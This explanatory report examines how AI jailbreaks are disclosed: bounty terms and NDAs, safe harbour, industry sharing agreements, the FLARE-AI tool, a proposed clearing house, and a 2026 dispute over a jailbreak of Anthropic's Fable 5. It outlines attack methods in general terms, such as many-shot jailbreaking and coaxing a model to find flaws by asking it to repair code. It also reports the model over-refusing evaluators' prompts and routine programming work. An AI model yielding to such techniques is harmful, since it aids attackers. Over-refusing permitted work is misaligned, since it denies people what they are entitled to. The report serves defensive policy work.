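Piao and colleagues found that 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI risks. They classed 17% of the companies as proactive, meaning that these companies explained how to report at least some AI problems. Another 44% had a policy that didn't address AI, and 39% either rejected AI reports or had no channel. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content.

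The 36% figure is a poor guide to the companies whose models might help someone build a weapon. Among model providers, only 8% had no reporting mechanism, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Companies may also fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through hidden instructions. Ten companies ran private bounties whose scope the researchers could not see. The researchers' record of changes ends in August 2025, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme began.

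The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes to companies' policies between 2018 and 2025, and at least twenty companies made one in 2024. Bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws usually paid the same as for ordinary flaws, though nine companies generally paid more and four paid less. A company that wants reports of AI flaws therefore seems able to fit them into an existing programme, but it first has to decide that a harmful answer is a flaw.

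### Advice from two British agencies

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute advised companies on running programmes for reporting jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses". Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, discusses how far software security methods apply to generative AI. It draws on the NCSC's guide to software vulnerability disclosure, the Institute's tests of safeguards, and the Institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

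According to the advice, a company should have mature security management and a working disclosure process before any outsider submits a report. Otherwise, as Rowe summarises the point in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, it may mishandle the reports it receives. It should also search for weaknesses itself and deal with those it finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists two further principles. The company should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number.

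OpenAI's five fixed questions meet the principle of a clear scope but leave out most jailbreaks. Google's thumbs-down button provides no tracking, so users cannot find out what happened to their reports.

The agencies welcomed the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity, what incentives to offer, and how companies might cooperate on an attack that works on several models. They also took no position on how public such a programme should be, the issue on which researchers and developers disagree most.

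### Is permanent secrecy justified?

Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may reveal the programme's existence and their own participation. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions or details of the classifiers. OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 bounty were "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA", the same words OpenAI (2025) used for GPT-5. These are summaries on the companies' websites, and the contracts may contain exceptions. Neither company's summary gives an end date for the duty of silence.

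Some secrecy is necessary. If a participant posts a working biological jailbreak on social media, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it, and the developer cannot take back any instructions people have already obtained. Participants also learn which questions the company treats as dangerous and how its defences work. Secrecy matters even more when the defence is not yet in use. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed to the public, so a leak would have let attackers prepare before the release.

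There is a case for staying silent even about jailbreaks that the developer considers resolved, because the original prompts may help an attacker find a variation that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't address this directly, but their proposal partly allows for it. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under the NDA, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or at the end of an agreed period. A general description could still help a skilled attacker know where to look.

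Safety is a much weaker reason for hiding that somebody found a universal jailbreak, how severe it was, or how long the developer took to block it. This information helps customers and governments compare companies, and is of little use to an attacker once the technique no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. The terms of Anthropic's bounty are one-sided. To advance its research, Anthropic may publish anything that participants submit, but they need its consent to publish their own findings. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them.

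Secrecy terms can also stop a researcher from warning other developers. A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the bounty terms don't clearly allow the finder to tell the other companies, and Anthropic's wording appears to forbid it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions for other affected developers and for governments, and eventually want an independent clearing house to pass the reports on.

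An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so a company cannot use one to stop rejected applicants from publishing. A careful researcher who would respect a 90-day embargo may also refuse to sign an NDA with no end date. Those who do sign remain bound even if the company rejects their submission and pays them nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers already publish on X instead. They also cite users of the forum Hacker News, one of whom wrote that the GPT-5.5 bounty matched their interests but that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Nobody seems to have counted how many reports the companies lose this way, and a few forum comments are not enough to estimate the number.

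According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. This argument supports Anthropic's $35,000 bounty, but it applies equally to hacking jailbreaks, for which Anthropic pays nothing. A researcher with a given jailbreak cannot choose between the programme that pays and the one that allows publication, because the two cover different harms.

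Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms for hacking to outside pressure, arguing that after the trouble over Fable 5, Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports credibly. The terms may also be looser because a software maker can often repair a weakness that a jailbroken model reveals, whereas no comparable repair can protect the public from a pathogen. Anthropic did not explain the difference in terms when it announced the cyber programme. The programme shows that a leading developer considers coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks workable for at least one serious harm. It is too new to show whether researchers report more under those terms, or whether more methods leak.

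### Safe harbour

Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's usage policy, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but only 18% of the others.

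In its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it alone decides who acted in good faith. The promise does not mention closing a researcher's account. It is also unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, because the programme concerns infrastructure and code. xAI's contact file contained no promise not to sue. Under its terms, researchers joined the bounty at their own risk and could recover no more than $200 in direct damages from the company.

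Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty are in a clearer position, since the company gives them a version of the model expressly for authorised attacks. They have to accept the NDA to get that permission. A researcher who wants to stay free to publish has to rely on the vaguer promise or on the company's goodwill.

### Would fear of lawsuits explain the silence?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of legal liability, as well as short staffing or poor organisation, may explain xAI's lack of response. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because someone suing them could use the record to prove negligence. By this reasoning, a company that confirms a jailbreak works creates evidence against itself, so it is safer not to answer.

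Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers worry about liability. They cite SB 3444, a bill that would limit claims against developers over mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 but backed away from it after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

The bill shows that one developer wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any developer ignored a report for that reason. OpenAI is also one of the two companies that pay for jailbreaks. Silence may not be legally safer, either. An automated reply is a record that the message arrived, so a victim's lawyer could argue that the company had a warning and did nothing.

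Reports often go unanswered even where this fear is less likely to be a factor. Piao and colleagues review earlier research in which people who report ordinary software bugs complained of slow responses, little feedback and disputes over severity. They also describe a team led by Nicholas Boucher, which warned several companies that an imperceptible change to a text could disrupt their language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. Barton-Cooper's report may have been neglected in the same way, but nothing he has published shows whether xAI was worried about lawsuits or had nobody reading the inbox.

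## Telling every affected developer: sharing agreements and clearing houses

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but the person who finds it may tell only one developer. Longpre and colleagues, who built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, write that researchers several times asked them where to report flaws affecting more than one company. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one run by MITRE had 53. Eight of the twelve reporting systems the team compared had some process for passing reports on, but the team found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

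### Anthropic's advance briefing in 2024

Developers have sometimes warned each other informally. In April 2024 Anthropic published a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, a technique that exploits the very long prompts newer models accept. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The technique worked on models from Anthropic and other companies.

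Anthropic said it had briefed other developers in confidence before publishing and had put some defences in place on its own systems. It published because it thought others would soon discover such a simple technique and hoped more researchers would work on a remedy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The announcement does not name the jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether many-shot jailbreaking was one of them. Either way, the warnings depended on Anthropic's goodwill and on contacts that most outside researchers lack.

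### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as the methods people use to try to break into or manipulate a model. They may also share evidence of dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own.

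Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all concerned with safety and security. A company that receives a jailbreak from a rival can use it to test its own model or improve its classifiers, but not to improve its product in general. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the people who build defences would get information they could act on.

Little is known about how much the members share. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for biology and hacking prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses. In May it credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements", but didn't say how many reports had been shared or give an example of a repair.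 Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use the channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

The press has reported only one specific use. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. Successful copying would hurt all three companies' business, so this example shows little about their willingness to share an embarrassing jailbreak.

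The agreement also leaves out xAI, whose Grok model did worst in FAR.AI's tests. Google is a member, and its Gemini model also did badly, so membership does not guarantee strong defences. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. Outside researchers cannot submit reports under the agreement.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, is mainly about outside researchers. Longpre and Appel set out three proposals in their summary of the paper, one each for researchers, developers and a new body between them.

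Researchers would follow a checklist for good-faith testing and fill in a standard flaw report. The table shows the report's main fields, completed for an invented jailbreak. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are imaginary companies. The first three have closed models, which run only on the developer's servers, and Dogwood has an open-weight model.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems affected | The current models of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, with version numbers |
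| Timestamps | When the researcher found the flaw and when she filed the report |
| Description | One way of phrasing requests gets past all four models' safeguards |
| How to reproduce it | The exact prompts and settings |
| Policies violated | Each developer's ban on help with weapons, fraud and hacking |
| Tags for setting priorities | Severe; affects several developers |
| Frequency | Harmful answers in 41 of 50 attempts on Alder's model, 36 on Birch's, 44 on Cedar's and 47 on Dogwood's |

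Developers would offer safe harbour and extend their bounties beyond security flaws. They would also provide a reporting channel that lets researchers stay anonymous and still answer questions while the developer works on a repair. An ordinary email address, which is all many companies offer, does not do this well.

Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act. That could include developers, government agencies, and companies that supply training data, host models or build them into apps. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

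### How FLARE-AI sends a report to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI puts part of this plan into practice. Longpre and several of the same researchers released it in July 2026, with contributors from CERT/CC. A report passes through the tool as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities.
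2. She names the affected models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, though the form can have up to 30.
3. The tool produces a file that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and stop there.
4. The tool suggests recipients from her answers. It proposes CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities and adds the developers of any models she has named.
5. If she selects CERT/CC, the tool converts the report to CERT/CC's format, including the affected companies and her plans for publication, and sends it.

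CERT/CC can then contact the companies and negotiate a disclosure date, as it does for software. Longpre and colleagues designed the tool so that a flaw affecting many systems triggers CERT/CC's procedure for cases with several vendors.

Evidence that FLARE-AI works is thin so far. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Some were security researchers who used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and asked for an "unknown" option, and the team made changes. These sessions tested whether people could use the form, and the team left to future work the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

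### A clearing house with its own deadlines

FLARE-AI delivers reports but has no staff to judge them or press for replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would do both. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identities it had checked, and grade the reports against a public standard with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Developers could also use it to share data for training classifiers.

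After the embargo, the clearing house would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from money that developers contribute. It would also publish how often each model had been jailbroken, how severely, and how long the developer took to respond. Severity grades would need a scale that the developers accept, perhaps the Frontier Model Forum's draft.

| Channel | Who can submit | Who receives the report | Who decides when to publish | Status |
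|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | Not stated | In use since 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the finder selects | The finder, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Released in July 2026 |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Researchers and users | Affected organisations, later the public | The Center | Proposed |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | People whose identity it has checked | Affected developers and governments | The clearing house | Proposed |

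The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies in several industries already exchange security warnings through ISACs. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that the administration wanted to "get that relationship right", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), discussions were continuing and he knew of no completion date.

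Some in the industry doubt that a new body is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both have an interest in that answer, since IT-ISAC is one of the existing centres and Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, but they may still be right about speed. However, a channel among member companies does not help a finder outside those companies unless it starts accepting outside reports.

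### One jailbreak and four developers

The table uses an invented jailbreak to show what a clearing house could do. The example uses a 45-day embargo, the period CERT/CC normally allows for software.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends her report to the clearing house. |
| 2 | Its staff reproduce the jailbreak on all four models and rate it severe. |
| 3 | All four developers receive the prompts at the same hour. A government office learns the severity and which models are affected, but does not get the prompts. |
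| 5 | Alder adds a classifier that blocks the technique. |
| 7 | Dogwood does the same for the chatbot it runs itself. Ten companies that host Dogwood's model for customers receive the classifier under the embargo, without the prompts. |
| 12 | Birch retrains its existing classifier. |
| 30 | Cedar's repair goes live, after its first attempt blocked too many harmless requests. Dogwood releases a new version of its model, trained to resist the technique. |
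| 38 | The clearing house tests all four models again and finds that the jailbreak now rarely works. |
| 45 | The clearing house publishes a notice, and the researcher receives credit and a bounty. |

Dogwood can protect its own chatbot, help the companies that host its model, and offer new users a safer version. But it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end.

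The notice should therefore go out on day 45 anyway. By then every developer has made the repairs it can, and further delay would mainly harm people who run old copies for honest purposes. A school that uses an old copy for homework help needs to know to install the new version or add a classifier. The notice can give the severity, the affected versions and each developer's repair date without explaining the method.

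Publishing the method and prompts, by contrast, could never make misuse of old copies of Dogwood's model less common. On the earlier formula, publication reduces harm only if *p* < *a* × *w*. An attacker with an old copy will not install a defence, so publication leaves the success rate unchanged and *p* equals *w*. The condition becomes *w* < *a* × *w*, which is impossible because *a*, the share of attackers who would get the method anyway, cannot exceed 1.

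Withholding the method may do little to stop people with technical skill, who can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further and then don't need a jailbreak. It mainly hinders people without that skill, and it also makes it harder to find variations that work on the closed models. For jailbreaks that yield help with weapons, these are probably sufficient reasons to withhold the prompts after day 45. The clearing house could review the decision every six months and release the method once it is widely known or the old model offers attackers nothing they can't easily get elsewhere.

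The fixed date also matters if a developer is slow. A short extension would have been reasonable if Cedar had shown on day 45 that its repair was nearly ready. But if Cedar had never replied, an extension would have rewarded it for ignoring the report and made everyone else wait longer for the warning.

### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

The best-known embargo of this kind concerned two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, which let a program read data it should not be able to see. They affected most modern computers, so chipmakers, operating-system developers and cloud companies had to prepare fixes. Researchers at Google told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Google normally allows 90 days before publishing, but it extended the deadline, and the companies agreed to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018.

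The flaws stayed secret for about seven months. Then outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, and inferred that the changes were meant to fix a serious flaw. After press reports on 2 January, the companies announced the flaws on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. Other research teams had also found the flaws independently during the embargo, so the secret would have been at risk even without the Linux changes.

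The companies' choices about whom to tell were also controversial. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. American cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel later told Congress that it had seen no sign that anyone had exploited them. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government used the early warning, but officials and members of Congress worried that it could have.

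CERT/CC was not told either. It first advised the public to replace the affected processors, which hardly anyone could do, and soon recommended software updates instead. Some smaller cloud companies also could not start work until the news broke. Even the companies with months of notice made mistakes. In late January, Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its updates because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

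The Spectre and Meltdown case gives some reason to think that AI developers could keep a shared vulnerability secret while they fix it. Rival companies kept a very valuable secret for months, and a developer that repairs a closed model on its own servers does not have to show anyone the code. Most jailbreak repairs should also take less time than redesigning how an operating system handles memory. But Spectre and Meltdown were hard to find and exploit, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can find a jailbreak by accident, so a seven-month embargo would probably be far too long for a jailbreak.

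The case also supports notifying governments and coordinators on the same day as companies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The difficulty is that each new recipient may leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of doing so during the embargo, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

In the invented case, sharing the prompts with the four developers and the government office carries a leak risk of about 10%. Adding the ten hosting companies would raise it to 26%, and with 50 recipients it would be 64%. The hosting companies therefore receive a classifier instead of the prompts. If one of them talks, attackers learn that a jailbreak exists but still have to find it.

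### Theft, competition law and silence

A clearing house that stores working jailbreaks for every major model would be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI avoids it by not keeping reports on a central server. But each recipient still gets a copy, so a thief could target any of them, and the least secure copy may be in an ordinary email inbox. The design limits the damage by giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

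Central storage also has benefits that FLARE-AI gives up. Somebody has to keep records to notice that two reports describe the same technique, enforce a deadline or calculate repair times. A clearing house could keep those records permanently but store the prompts in a separate system and delete the prompts once developers no longer need them for testing. The shared training data that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest would be harder to protect, because it is useful only if several companies can access it.

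Competition law is a less obvious obstacle. Rivals may break it if they agree on prices or coordinate their business plans. A warning about a jailbreak does neither, but a joint decision to delay a product until everyone had fixed the flaw might look more suspicious. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, but Meserole still asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition law and export controls, which restrict the transfer of some technology abroad. He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public.

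The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share information about cyber threats, including from some competition claims. Congress has kept it in force through short extensions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in February that one had run to 30 January and that the House had proposed another to 30 September. The law was written for attacks on computer systems, so it may not cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon. A clearing house would somewhat lower the legal risk of sharing, because each developer would deal with a neutral body and would not need to discuss its plans with competitors.

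Companies may also share less if taking part in a voluntary channel triggers a duty to report to a regulator, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. The Forum is an association of developers and so has reason to prefer fewer duties, but the incentive it describes is real. A legislature could reduce the problem by basing the duty on the event, so that a company would have to file the same report whether or not it had warned its rivals.

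Finally, developers may ignore the reports they receive, and one cause could be volume. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that many near-identical reports, differing only slightly in their prompts, could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning. It would also help if a clearing house graded reports, because a developer would then receive one tested report instead of dozens of unverified ones.

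However, a clearing house could not make an unwilling company act. When Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak to xAI, he got an automated reply, and a neutral sender might have got the same. Barton-Cooper and Gleave admit that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage, and hope that legal and regulatory pressure will persuade them. A clearing house could still publish a record showing that a company received a verified report and did not confirm a repair by the deadline. Customers could act on that record, and so could a regulator with the power to demand a fix.

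## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the government order of June 2026

In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model so tightly that its maker switched it off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading model.

The model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had been available for three days. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company had offered it only to selected organisations since April, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, for defensive work, and to the public as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards. If Fable's classifiers flagged a request as risky, an older and weaker model,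 Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 15–16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
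| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### How the report reached the government

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the newly released Fable. Amazon offers Claude through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a large stake in the model's success. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic".

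On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. According to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, he mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

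Anthropic probably had the report first, but nobody has published the date it arrived. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon had tested the safeguards. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, bug-bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris writes that Anthropic had sent her the paper for her opinion and that nobody expected an export control to follow, which gives some further support to the view that Anthropic had it first. But an article in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2026), calls the document the White House's report, so Anthropic's copy could have come from Amazon or from officials.

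If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, it followed the first step of coordinated disclosure but gave Anthropic little time to fix the problem. Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to the White House, whereas CERT/CC normally gives a software company 45 days. Jassy may not have meant to start a formal process, since he raised the problem on a call about something else.

Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) reports that Amazon would not confirm that the conversations took place. The company said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

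The government has also given few details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter to Anthropic, and the department's export-control bureau did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Most of the administration's side comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem and declined to do anything (*They screwed us*, 2026).

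Anthropic's side disputes this. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* adds that officials had first sought a pause, and that Anthropic says they never explained why. Both versions could be partly true, since Anthropic considered the finding minor and officials may have taken its arguments about severity as a refusal to act.

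The jailbreak may not have been the only cause of the order. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company they linked to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it cut that company off when asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

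### The order and its withdrawal

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

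Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed over 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic knew who would be using it. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

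When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he referred to the department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to the German broadcaster DW. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

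### What Amazon's researchers found

Moussouris says she is apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat".

By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Moussouris considers the repair and testing ordinary defensive work and says the model behaved as it should.

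Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls test scripts, since defenders can check a repair by trying the attack again, though attackers can use the same script.

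Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Anthropic tried eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the single exploit demonstration and says all eight could produce it.

These tests are the best evidence that the finding was minor, but Anthropic ran them on its own behalf and did not say how many attempts each model needed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken with the technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter against the order, but their signatures are weaker evidence about this jailbreak because most had not seen the paper.

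Amazon's researchers tested the technique on code with known and planted flaws, which a weaker model may well find. Officials therefore had reason to ask whether the same request would make Fable find flaws that no weaker model could. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but showing that weaker models can match the paper's results doesn't by itself answer that question. A direct test would have applied the technique to much harder code.

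### The new classifier

Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier to target the behaviour before Fable returned. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through may contain some information, but too little to help an attacker.

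The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued its order.

The extra blocking of routine programming work is the kind of drawback that Moussouris predicted. Anthropic has not said how many harmless requests it affects. Fable was already strict before this change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the original release because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed debugging and the repair of simple or already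 known vulnerabilities among the uses it does not intend to block, so the new classifier stops some of the work that Anthropic wants to allow.

The classifier may also add little protection. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. An attacker may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. The classifier would be more valuable if the technique also worked on harder targets, where Fable is more capable than Opus 4.8.

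### Pliny's public claim

A different claim about Fable attracted attention in the same week. Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. He said he had used several AI agents to extract information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said were Fable's internal instructions.

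Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak of its main safeguards. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained general information already public. Pliny had persuaded the model to keep talking after it refused, but the classifiers run separately and still worked. Outsiders could not easily check this account, because a screenshot does not show which model wrote an answer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), nonetheless treated the restriction on cyberattacks as already broken.

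Anthropic and the press accounts of Jassy's calls trace the government's order to Amazon's report. Some people thought Pliny's post caused it, and 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* makes that connection. 0DIN sells a tool for testing models against known attacks.

Pliny disclosed his finding to everyone at once. It covered several kinds of harm, and people publicly disputed whether his evidence was real. Nobody disputed that the technique found by Amazon's researchers worked, though their paper was private and covered only one kind of task. The Amazon paper had far more effect, at least partly because a chief executive described it to a cabinet member. A government that learns of jailbreaks this way will tend to hear about the ones well-connected people find, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

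### A scale for severity

The two sides disagreed largely about how serious the finding was, and they had no shared way to measure it. After Fable returned, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the draft scale described earlier, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table shows what gets a low or high score on each of the scale's four axes.

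| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
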